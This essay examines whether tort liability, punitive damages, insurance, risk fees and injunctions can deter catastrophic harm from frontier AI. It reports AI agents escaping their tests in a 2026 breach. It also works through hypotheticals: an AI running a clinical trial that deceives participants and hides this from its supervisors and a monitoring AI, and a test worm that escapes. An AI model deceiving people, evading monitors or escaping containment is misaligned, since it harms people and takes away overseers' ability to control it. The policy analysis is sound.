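Economists have tested the theory on polluters, whose damage can cost more than they are able to pay. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Pat Akey and Ian Appel (2021) studied a 1998 US Supreme Court ruling on when a parent company must pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution. The ruling gave parents more protection in parts of the country where courts had made them pay fairly readily, and changed little elsewhere. After the ruling, toxic emissions from subsidiaries of the newly protected parents rose by 5% to 9% relative to those of other subsidiaries. The evidence suggested that these subsidiaries were investing less in reducing pollution, rather than producing more.

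Companies also seem to organise themselves so that victims can't reach most of their assets. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, compared US industries that exposed their workers to more dangerous substances with those that exposed them to less dangerous ones. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

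Akey and Appel found a modest effect, and it concerns pollution that factories release and measure every year. A company deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster that has never happened might respond differently. Ringleb and Wiggins offer weaker evidence, because there are many reasons to set up a small company besides avoiding liability. Their result also applies only partly to frontier AI, because a shell company couldn't afford to train a frontier model, though it could easily adapt and sell someone else's.

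### How much the owners could lose

Limited liability protects individual investors as well as parent companies. Someone who owns $1 million of shares in a developer can lose at most $1 million, whether the developer does $10 billion of damage or $10 trillion.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay $20 billion, about the most that any company can insure against, but that many start-ups probably couldn't. He thought Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, might manage it by raising more money. But Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November 2026, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The largest developers could now survive a $20 billion judgment, but none could pay $10 trillion.

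Much of a company's market value reflects expected future profits, which might vanish after a disaster, so victims might collect much less than that value. Market value is a better guide to deterrence, because shareholders would lose those profits too. By that measure, a developer worth more than $2 trillion would accept the delay in the example, and a few technology companies are worth that much. But they would refuse if the delay cost $90 billion, even though it would still be worth the cost to society.

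Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and favours a form of compulsory insurance, was surprised to conclude that developers' inability to pay damages was not the main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He thinks competition for customers matters more. A developer will win business by stopping its chatbot from making things up, but may only lose time by preventing a rare disaster. He cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after releasing the model.

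If he is right, lawsuits over small accidents may do less than hoped to prevent large ones, because developers already have commercial reasons to prevent many of the small ones. The Hugging Face breach is a partial exception because it was a near miss.

Altman and Musk might still care about things the formula leaves out, such as their reputations. They would also want to stay out of prison, which is why Shavell lists criminal penalties among the possible remedies. Prison can still be a threat to someone who has already lost all their money. But a prosecutor, like a claimant, needs a working court and proof of who was responsible.

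### Proving who caused the harm

A developer that can afford to pay damages still won't have to if nobody can show that it caused the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company made it. Investigators would try much harder after an attack that killed a million people, but the families would still have to show that the attacker got important help from a particular model rather than from another model or a textbook.

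The developer could also argue that the attacker was to blame. US courts usually do not hold a defendant liable if it could not have foreseen the misuse of its product. AI companies have publicly acknowledged that people might misuse their models, so this defence could be hard to sustain. But judges have much freedom in deciding what is foreseeable, and some have protected gun makers even when the misuse was easy to foresee. Judges also sometimes limit a company's liability for a very large harm because they think "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability would be unfair. The developer might then pay less than it could afford.

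The case would be easier to prove if the developer's own system did the damage. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a company that asks its model to write a computer worm as a test. The worm escapes and damages millions of machines. They thought the company could plausibly be liable under existing negligence law. The July breach was a different kind of escape, but OpenAI's records similarly link the harm to its agents. So the threat of damages is probably stronger for breakouts than for misuse, as long as the courts still function after the breakout.

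Even a strong case can take years, or occasionally decades, to reach a final judgment. Most claims settle before then, so courts have few chances to explain how much care they expect. Trout notes that managers usually hold their posts for only a few years. They may not worry much about a judgment that would come long after they leave.

### Insurers' exclusions for AI

In principle, insurance could make up for a developer's lack of money. The insurer would charge for the whole risk and could refuse to cover a developer that took too few precautions. But Shavell points out that someone who can't pay for the harm has little reason to insure against it. If the man with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium would pay for losses he would never have had to bear. For the developer with $1 trillion, it would be 90%. Insurers also couldn't sell the developer that much cover. Trout puts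 the surplus of all US property and casualty insurers at around $1.1 trillion, about a ninth of the harm in the example.

Some insurers are now refusing to cover AI risks much smaller than a catastrophe. Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for US insurers, produced exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. They define generative AI as any system that learns from data and can create content or responses, including text, images and code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. One exclusion removes cover for bodily injury and property damage, among other things. By July, more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, a lawyer told Insurance Journal in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Other insurers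 have gone further with "absolute" exclusions, which remove all cover if a claim involves the use or development of AI, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap*.

These exclusions are not universal. In September, most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). When a policy is ambiguous, courts tend to side with the customer. In October, John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

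The new wording may not matter much for a catastrophe. Trout says that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payout for a single claim. He concludes that the economy was already largely uninsured against catastrophic AI risks.

Less insurance is bad for victims, but it's harder to predict how it affects developers' care. Shavell imagines an electricity company worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the company trains its workers, the company may save money on training, because the insurer would pay for an accident. Without the cover, the company would risk its own $200 million and might train them properly. Insurers would probably find a frontier model even harder to judge than a training programme. An uninsured developer might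 therefore be more careful than an insured one, though still not careful enough.

The United States has accepted a similar gap for nuclear power since 1957, under a federal law that caps the industry's liability for an accident at the most insurance it can get. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the damage an accident can do.

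### Would fear of death be enough?

People who run AI companies would die along with everyone else if AI caused human extinction, so self-preservation gives them a reason to be careful even though no court would be left to punish them. This deterrent doesn't depend on judges, insurers or proof of causation.

However, people who act out of self-preservation count only their own share of the loss. In a country of 330 million, an attack that killed a million people at random would give an executive there a 1 in 330 chance of dying. The same problem arises with extinction, even though it would kill every executive. Suppose a developer has 100 executives and large shareholders, and each values their own life at $1 billion, a hundred times the figure that US regulators use. Cutting the risk of extinction from 2% to 1% would be worth $1 billion to them in total, so they would still refuse to spend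 $20 billion on it. The same cut would be worth $800 trillion to the world's eight billion people, at the regulators' figure of $10 million each. Many executives presumably care about other people too, and that might restrain them more than fear for their own lives.

Developers may also think the risk is lower than other people do. Suppose five developers could each release a similar model, and the true chance of disaster is 2%. Their own estimates are 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 3.5%. The average is right, but the developer that thinks the risk is 0.5% will probably release first. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins the auction. This weakens the threat of damages as well as the motive of self-preservation, because a developer that underestimates the chance of a disaster also underestimates what it can expect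 to pay.

Even people who think the risk is high may keep developing AI. Trout cites a 2023 estimate by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, of a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. Anthropic has kept building more powerful models. That isn't necessarily reckless, because if its rivals would build such models anyway, stopping would make Amodei only slightly safer, and he might reduce the danger for everyone by continuing and being more careful than the others. But if every developer reasons this way, none of them will stop, even if they fear dying in the catastrophe.

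## Can liability law be changed to reach catastrophic risk?

A developer has too little to fear from a lawsuit over a catastrophe that would bankrupt it or close the courts. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that lawmakers can fix this by making developers pay earlier, after accidents small enough to leave victims who can sue. He proposes three changes:

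1. Strict liability for training and deploying dangerous AI systems, so that victims don't have to prove carelessness.
2. Punitive damages for near misses, based on the catastrophe that the developer risked.
3. Compulsory liability insurance, with developers of more dangerous models having to buy more cover.

His main argument is that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. Officials can require existing precautions, but they can't write rules that would guarantee safety, and they have no good way to make companies look for new ones. A developer that expects to pay for the risks it takes has a reason to look for new precautions, and to wait if it isn't confident that a model is safe.

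A post from the think tank LawAI adds that people don't have to agree on the size of the risk beforehand, because what a developer pays depends on the injuries its systems turn out to cause. This applies more to ordinary damages than to Weil's punitive damages, which require a court to estimate the risk. If a legislature set the rules in advance, fear of liability might be enough to make developers more careful. Weil told AXRP that his scheme could work without any company ever paying out.

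### Making developers easier to sue

Of the three changes, strict liability attracted the most attention in 2026. Its supporters want courts to class frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, formerly called "ultrahazardous." Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares developing frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. Porcaro (2026) published *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. Porcaro wrote that advanced AI creates some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove, and that American tort law already has a framework for deciding who should pay.

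Weil prefers strict liability because courts usually ask narrow questions in negligence cases. If a driver hits a pedestrian, he told AXRP, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough. He expects a court to ask whether a developer skipped some standard precaution, but not whether it should have built the model at all. Under negligence, a victim loses if nobody knows of a precaution that would have prevented the accident.

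In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, thinks negligence law can cover the release of a dangerous model. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use, and he expects juries to see the release of a dangerous model in a similar way. He also looked for lawsuits in which a developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour, and found none. The developers instead said that they had taken reasonable precautions. To help victims who can't find or afford technical experts, he would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to commit suicide.

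Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that the bill Hawley announced would cover companies that design agents recklessly and users who deploy them recklessly. This is not strict liability, and recklessness is harder to prove than negligence. Hugging Face's lawyers might still be able to prove it, since OpenAI's staff let the test continue despite the warnings in June.

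At Hawley's hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, encouraged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability for developers. He said that victims could already bring civil cases under state tort law, and that the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could also help. He was less hopeful about criminal law, because a prosecutor may have to prove intent, a requirement that legislators wrote with human offenders in mind.

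Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, warns that holding AI companies strictly liable might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push the companies into their customers' businesses. A developer can't control what other people do with a model once it publishes the weights, so it might stop publishing them if it had to pay for any resulting harm. And if it had to pay whenever a hospital misused its model, it might prefer to sell medical services itself so that it could control how the model was used.

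Ramakrishnan adds that a model able to attack computer networks can also help defend them. Strict liability would charge the developer for the attacks without crediting it for those that other people used the model to prevent. Weil would rather pay developers for such benefits directly, with grants or prizes, than let them impose risks on strangers for free.

The European Union already has a form of strict liability for defective products, and its revised Product Liability Directive explicitly extends this to software, including AI systems. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person still has to show that the product was defective and caused the injury. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the person has shown that it is likely. The directive also ends member states' option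 to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products, a cap that could be as low as €70 million.

Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive, because only individuals can. The directive probably wouldn't cover an unreleased model that escapes from a test either, since the developer hasn't yet put it on the market. And unless a member state has decided otherwise, a company can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence might help a developer whose model did something nobody had foreseen.

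A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people and companies suing for negligence. Courts could have ordered developers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could sometimes have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the harmful output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. National laws still govern negligence claims of this kind.

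All these measures would help by making victims more likely to win. But none would let victims collect more than the developer owns, or collect anything if the courts no longer exist. In the earlier example, the $20 billion delay was worth only $10 billion to the developer even when victims were certain to win.

### Making a near miss pay for a catastrophe

Punitive damages are the part of Weil's plan that could reach an uncompensable harm. In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and it hides this from its human supervisors and the weaker AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so the ordinary damages come to $10 million.

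The jury also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. That is an expected loss of $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages. The system had shown that it would deceive people to achieve its goals, and its developer could not have been confident beforehand that the deception would be minor.

However, charging the developer once for the expected loss is too little if the near miss was unlikely. Suppose evaluators find a 10% chance that a model is capable of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would do so if it could. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.01%, and the expected loss is $1 billion. If there is only a 1% chance of a related near miss, a $1 billion award would cost the developer just $10 million on average. To raise that average to $1 billion, courts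 would have to award $100 billion in punitive damages for each near miss, or $1 trillion if near misses were ten times rarer.

The table shows what happens if the developer has $1 trillion in assets, ignoring the much smaller ordinary damages.

| Chance of a near miss | Punitive damages needed | What the developer could pay | Its expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
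| 1% | $100 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 billion |
| 0.01% | $10 trillion | $1 trillion | $100 million |

Because the catastrophe would cost ten times what the developer owns, the developer pays for the whole risk only if a near miss is at least ten times as likely as the catastrophe. If near misses are any rarer, the developer can't pay for all of the risk, which is the judgment-proof problem again. At $10 million a life, the deaths of all eight billion people would cost $80,000 trillion, so near misses would have to be 80,000 times as likely as extinction. If the chance of extinction is one in a million, the figure Weil uses in one example, near misses would need a chance of only 8%. If the chance of extinction is 1%, the requirement can't be met, because the chance of a near miss would have to be more than 100%.

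Weil's scheme can greatly improve a developer's behaviour even when the developer can't pay in full. The developer in the earlier example refused a $20 billion delay that would have cut the chance of a $10 trillion harm from 2% to 1%. Suppose near misses are five times as likely as the catastrophe, and the delay would also halve their chance, from 10% to 5%. A full award would be $2 trillion, so any near miss would cost the developer its entire $1 trillion. The $20 billion delay would therefore save it $50 billion in expected payments, and it would accept the delay even if it knew that no court would survive the catastrophe. This is the best argument for repairing liability, and it depends only on having a working court after the near miss.

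### Weil's formula

A jury would also have to divide the punitive damages among the victims of different accidents. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for one victim's award:

> S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the victim's punitive award. N is the expected loss, such as the $1 billion above, from harms too large to compensate. CP is the victim's ordinary damages, and CT is the expected total of the harm the developer could compensate. EP measures how much the precautions that would have prevented this kind of accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average of that measure over all accidents.

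Suppose a model causes two accidents, each doing $5 million of harm to one victim. In the first, an agent deceives its supervisors. Precautions that halved the harm from such deception would also halve the risk of catastrophe, so EP is 1. In the second, the model gives the wrong dose of a medicine. Halving the harm from that kind of mistake would cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, so EP is 0.2. The average EP is 0.6. If N is $1 billion and CT is the $10 million of harm done, the victim of the deception gets about $833 million and the victim of the wrong dose gets about $167 million. A developer would then have a much stronger reason to prevent deception.

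The weights determine how the victims share the $1 billion but don't change the total. If both accidents had been wrong doses, the two awards would still total $1 billion but would give the developer little reason to work on the greater danger. Weil would restrict punitive damages to accidents related to the risk of catastrophe, so much depends on which accidents a court accepts as near misses.

CT causes a bigger problem. Weil defines it as *expected* harm but then suggests that a jury could estimate the harm the system has actually done, which can be a very different number. If the only possible accident would cost $10 million and has a 1% chance of happening, the expected harm is $100,000. Dividing by $100,000 multiplies the award by 100 and produces the $100 billion that full deterrence requires. Dividing by the $10 million of actual harm produces $1 billion, so the developer expects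 to pay for only a hundredth of the risk. Weil's clinical trial example has the same weakness unless such a near miss was almost certain to happen. A legislature that adopted his formula would need to use expected harm, which is much harder for a jury to estimate.

### Rare, hidden and disputed near misses

Weil admits that his plan depends on near misses. He writes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that punitive damages won't deter developers who expect no near misses. But he thinks developers don't need to see many of them, only to believe that one is likely to come before the catastrophe. The record of 2026 supports him so far, since the Hugging Face breach was the kind of failure he had in mind. That record is less reassuring about a treacherous turn, and gradual disempowerment might produce no near miss at all.

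Developers might also prevent small failures without reducing the large risk. For example, a company could train its agents not to deceive trial participants without making them any less willing to deceive people when more was at stake. The formula partly addresses this, because awards grow as accidents become rarer. In the table, a developer that cuts the chance of a near miss from 10% to 0.1% without making a catastrophe less likely still expects to pay $1 billion. But cutting the chance again, to 0.01%, saves it $900 million in expected payments without making the public any safer. Such a developer would gain most by preventing the last few near misses, the warnings people would most need.

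Developers might find it even cheaper to hide the failures, or never to look for them. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the worst effects of liability in general, because society relies on developers to find out what their models can do. The prospect of paying $100 billion for a single near miss would make the temptation much stronger. He suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose the harm they cause, and personal liability for directors who hire no independent investigators and then preside over a catastrophe. He doubts these changes would be enough.

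He also worries about what a developer would do between an accident and the judgment. A developer that already expects to lose everything would have nothing more to lose from another disaster, so it could rationally gamble on rushing out a profitable new model that might save it. Weil's plan would put more developers in this position, because it would make near misses ruinous too.

Quantifying a catastrophe that didn't happen is also difficult. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects that courts would struggle to find accidents reliably linked to uninsurable risks and that their estimates would be improvised and erratic. Developers would get only a vague signal about what to fix, and might decide that good lawyers were a better investment than safety research.

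Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on an estimate of the risk, even if unstated. Regulators must estimate it before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury knows how the system failed and can hear experts from both sides. The jury must still judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it at the time, since the catastrophe didn't happen. The economist Robin Hanson once suggested taking the decision almost entirely away from juries by using a fixed formula that would raise damages for each danger sign present from a set list. Weil thought the formula arbitrary but would welcome a better one.

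He also argues that juries needn't be accurate, as long as they don't err more in one direction than the other. That is true of small awards, but not of very large ones. Suppose the right award is $1 trillion, and half of all juries would award $200 billion and the other half $1.8 trillion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $1 trillion can't pay the higher one in full, so it expects to pay only $600 billion. Awards therefore deter catastrophic risk less when juries disagree more about it.

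Existing law would block most of these punitive awards. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. The award in Weil's clinical trial example is 200 times the ordinary damages, and a $100 billion award on top of $10 million in ordinary damages would be 10,000 times. Weil hopes that a statute would meet part of the constitutional objection by giving companies fair warning. He doesn't expect judges to make the change, and notes that they have ignored a similar proposal from two more prominent scholars, A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell.

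Liability would also do little to constrain a government that ran its own AI projects, or a foreign developer with few assets in the country where it did the damage. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, but he concedes that the United States and China may not agree to one.

In 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now thinks they are appearing, and that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone gets hurt.

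### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Weil's third change would require someone other than the developer to judge the risk before deployment. A regulator would decide how much insurance cover a model needed, based on its dangerous capabilities. The developer could deploy the model only if an insurer would sell it an affordable policy or if it set aside enough money of its own. This would help with developers that underestimate the danger, because an insurer loses money if it makes the same mistake. Weil accepts that the plan is partly an ex ante obligation, one that applies before any harm occurs.

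Insurers can't cover much of a catastrophe. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) uses a version of the standard tests for an insurable risk, one of which is that the maximum loss must be limited. Extinction fails that test. A regulator that demanded $10 trillion of cover would in effect impose a ban, because nobody could sell that much. If the regulator demanded only $20 billion, about the most that any company can buy, the insurer would have no reason to worry about losses above that amount.

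Near-miss awards could partly solve this, because an insurer that had to pay them would care about the risk of catastrophe. But these awards would be punitive damages, and several states, including California and New York, generally don't let companies insure against those, so lawmakers would have to change that rule too.

The Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law, caps the American nuclear industry's liability and requires two layers of coverage. Each large reactor site must have $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, every reactor operator in the country must contribute. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts this second layer at about $13 billion, but it is closer to $15 billion because an inflation adjustment in 2023 raised each reactor's maximum contribution to about $158 million. Once that money runs out, the operators owe nothing more and Congress decides what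 to do for the remaining victims.

Fifteen billion dollars is a large sum for an insurance scheme, but it would cover only a small part of the cost of a catastrophe. Japan's government, for example, has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, including the clean-up, at more than 20 trillion yen, or well over $100 billion.

The nuclear liability scheme gives operators a reason to watch one another. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the industry's mutual insurer, which the operators own together, requires its members to join an institute that inspects their plants and shares what it learns. When managers at one utility ignored the institute's warnings, it sent them to the utility's board and the federal regulator. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

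Trout favors a similar system for AI. The developer alone would be liable for a catastrophic accident, or one that could easily have become catastrophic, whether or not it had been careful. It would have to buy insurance up to a fixed cap. Trout thinks that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would mainly make developers build less, not take more care. Even with a cap, a developer could face more of the risk than it does now, because its assets already limit what it can pay. If a developer worth $50 billion had to insure itself for $200 billion, it would face four times as much of the risk, provided that the insurer priced the risk well.

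Weil rejects the nuclear model because it leaves the worst part of the risk with the public. He thinks this is tolerable for reactors, which engineers know how to make safe, but not for frontier AI. Trout's answer about assets is a good one for accidents costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. But Weil is right that a $200 billion cap would leave others to bear 98% of a $10 trillion loss.

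A mutual might also work less well for AI companies than it did for utilities. Most American utilities had local monopolies when they set up the nuclear institute, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. They might cooperate more if each had to pay for the others' accidents. An article in Lawfare proposes "shared residual liability", under which frontier developers would together cover what the responsible company couldn't pay. This would make several companies' assets available to pay a judgment, and give each company a reason to object when a rival took a reckless risk. But even $5 trillion in combined assets would cover only half of a $10 trillion harm, and the companies would probably try to get the government to pay some of their share.

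### Paying the state in advance

Governments often end up paying for disasters whether or not they promised to. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that a government might as well make the promise beforehand and ask companies for something in return, such as security measures or fees. The nuclear scheme has made the government a modest profit. Tran is warier of public money because taxpayers could cover the losses while companies kept the profits, which might lead companies to take more risks.

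The fees can reduce that danger only if they depend on how careful the company is. According to Trout, the government charged nuclear operators for its guarantee at a fixed rate per unit of each plant's maximum power output, so an operator paid the same fee however well it ran the plant.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that large developers pay a fee for each training run, based on its estimated risk. A run with a 0.01% chance of causing a $10 trillion harm would cost $1 billion. For the developer considering the $20 billion delay, waiting would cut the fee from $200 billion to $100 billion, so it would wait. The proposal doesn't depend on a near miss occurring or a court surviving the catastrophe, because the government would already have the money. Of the financial proposals, this one addresses uncompensable harm most directly.

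Trout acknowledges that his proposed government scheme isn't really insurance in the worst cases, since a government can't compensate anyone after human extinction. He describes the fee as a kind of tax on risk, and would spend some of the revenue on safety research that developers also choose to fund. For a model with a 1% chance of causing extinction, the fee would be $800 trillion, which amounts to a ban.

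The fee will be accurate only if the estimate of risk is, and a government knows less about a model than its developer does. Trout would therefore survey experts every year, including the developers. Each would estimate the risk and predict the others' answers, and would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. In theory, experts earn the most by answering honestly if they expect most of the others to do so. Developers have a reason to understate their own risks, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. (Developers would still have a reason to exaggerate their rivals' risks.) Trout admits that the method needs more testing. It can also reward experts for honest estimates that are wrong.

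Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, suggests a more modest start. The US government has for years required insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. An insurer might have to estimate its losses if an AI-assisted attack shut down the East Coast power grid for two weeks, for example. This would replace some guesswork about the size of the harm, but not about its probability. The right fee, premium or punitive award would be a hundred times larger if the chance of such an attack were 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000.

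## Can courts or governments stop a harm before it happens?

If a developer is charged a fee for each training run, it can still choose to pay and go ahead. A judge or a government can sometimes take that decision away from the developer. For example, a court can grant an injunction, which is an order to do or stop doing something, before anybody gets hurt.

In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her. He had recently left a mental health facility, and she was certain he would use the chatbot against her again. By the following week a judge had ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was easy to give because the woman could name the man and his account, which OpenAI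 had already suspended.

### Likely harm and possible harm

A preliminary injunction is a court order that lasts while a lawsuit is going on. Suppose a builder is about to fell a 300-year-old oak, and his neighbour says the tree is hers. If the court waited for a trial, the tree could be gone by the time she won, and no payment would replace it. Lawyers call this kind of harm irreparable, and preventing it is the main reason for a court to act early.

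The US Supreme Court set the current federal test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute over whether the Navy's sonar training off California would injure whales and other marine mammals. Anyone asking for a preliminary injunction has to show that:

1. they are likely to win the case;
2. they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
3. the balance of hardship between the two sides favours them;
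4. the order would be in the public interest.

The lower courts had thought a "possibility" of irreparable harm was enough if the claimant had a strong case. The majority found this too lenient. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, pointing out that judges had long used a sliding scale, sometimes granting relief on a lower chance of harm when the claimant was very likely to win.

For a catastrophic risk, a great deal depends on the word "likely". Take the developer that could spend $20 billion on a delay and so cut the chance of a $10 trillion harm from 2% to 1%. In 1986 Richard Posner, a federal judge known for applying economics to law, suggested that a court should grant a preliminary injunction if

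> P × harm to the claimant without the order > (1 − P) × harm to the defendant with it

where P is the probability that the claimant deserves to win. Say that P is 60%. The delay is worth $100 billion to the public, so the left side is $60 billion. The right side is 40% of $20 billion, or $8 billion. Posner's formula favours the order by a wide margin. But a judge who followed *Winter* strictly would refuse it, because a 2% chance of disaster doesn't make the disaster likely. Nor would it help to show that the disaster would be ten times worse.

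Courts have good reasons to be strict about preliminary injunctions. A judge often decides on one within weeks, before the sides have exchanged most of their evidence, and the order can cost the defendant a great deal of money before anyone has proved that it did something wrong. For the same reason, federal claimants normally have to put up money in case the order is mistaken. A judge can set a small sum for a charity, but no charity could cover the loss if the delay cost the defendant $20 billion.

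*Winter* binds only the federal courts, and the main lawsuits of autumn 2026 over rogue AI agents are in the state courts of California and Florida. California judges weigh the claimant's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, which is closer to Ginsburg's sliding scale. Florida courts generally presume irreparable harm when the government sues to enforce a law that protects the public.

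### Appeals that suspend a decision

In some fields, the law delays an irreversible act while somebody reviews it. American courts can stay an execution while they decide the prisoner's appeal, and sometimes do so hours before the scheduled time. In *Gebremedhin v. France* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights held that an asylum seeker who may face torture after removal must have an appeal that automatically suspends the removal, since an appeal that succeeded after the torture would be little use.

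These rules can also protect people against risks well below 50%. The US Supreme Court said in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987) that someone with a 10% chance of being shot or tortured in their home country could have the "well-founded fear" that asylum requires. The court is stricter when it thinks a mistake can be corrected. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), it held that deportation is not always irreparable, since a person who wins the appeal can come back. Someone who wants to stay in the country during the appeal therefore usually has to ask for a stay and justify it.

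A suspensive appeal would be hard to apply to the release of a dangerous AI model because it needs an official decision to suspend, and a developer doesn't usually need an official's permission to train or release a model. By contrast, a state has to order an execution or a deportation and notify a particular person, who then has a strong reason to appeal. With AI, it is also unclear who should be able to appeal. If anyone who might die in a catastrophe could delay a release by appealing, everyone could, and no developer would ever release a model. A legislature would first have to require official permission and then choose who could challenge it.

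### The collider cases

The closest precedent for suing over human extinction is a case about a particle accelerator. In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, which the European laboratory CERN had built under the border between France and Switzerland. They feared that it might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into the same kind of matter. CERN's physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying any planets.

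No American court decided whether the collider at CERN was safe. In *Sancho v. US Department of Energy*, the trial judge dismissed the case in September 2008 because the US government had paid for less than a tenth of the machine, too little for the American law on environmental reviews to apply. In August 2010 the appeals court upheld the dismissal because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a claim. Standing in federal court requires a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. "Speculative fear of future harm" did not qualify. The United States was also only an observer at CERN, so an order against the US government wouldn't have stopped the collider.

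The Large Hadron Collider had been colliding protons at record energies for almost five months when the court ruled on Wagner and Sancho's appeal. If they had been right about the physics, the ruling might have come too late to prevent the harm they feared.

A woman raised the same fear before Germany's Constitutional Court, which rejected her complaint in 2010. She had argued that even a tiny probability should be enough when the possible damage is the end of the world. The judges replied that, however large the feared disaster, she still had to give a coherent account of how it could happen. Otherwise, anybody could block any research by imagining something terrible enough.

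The law professor Eric Johnson thought that courts could do better than avoid the question. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains why a judge would find it hard. The physics was beyond any court, and nearly everyone who understood it had a career that depended on particle physics. Cost-benefit analysis also fails, because even a minute probability multiplied by the loss of everything can outweigh any benefit. Johnson suggested that a judge look instead at how the safety case had been made, including whether the theory behind it had kept changing, whether the calculations might contain mistakes, and whether the people who made it had reasons to fool themselves. He noted that physicists had first said colliders could not make black holes, then that any black holes would evaporate, and then, when some people doubted this, that old and dense stars had survived similar collisions.

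Johnson's questions are useful for AI, but a judge would find it harder to dismiss the whole subject as speculation. CERN's scientists said there was no danger, whereas AI executives have said in public that there is, and agents have already broken out of their tests. The step from those breakouts to a catastrophe is still speculative.

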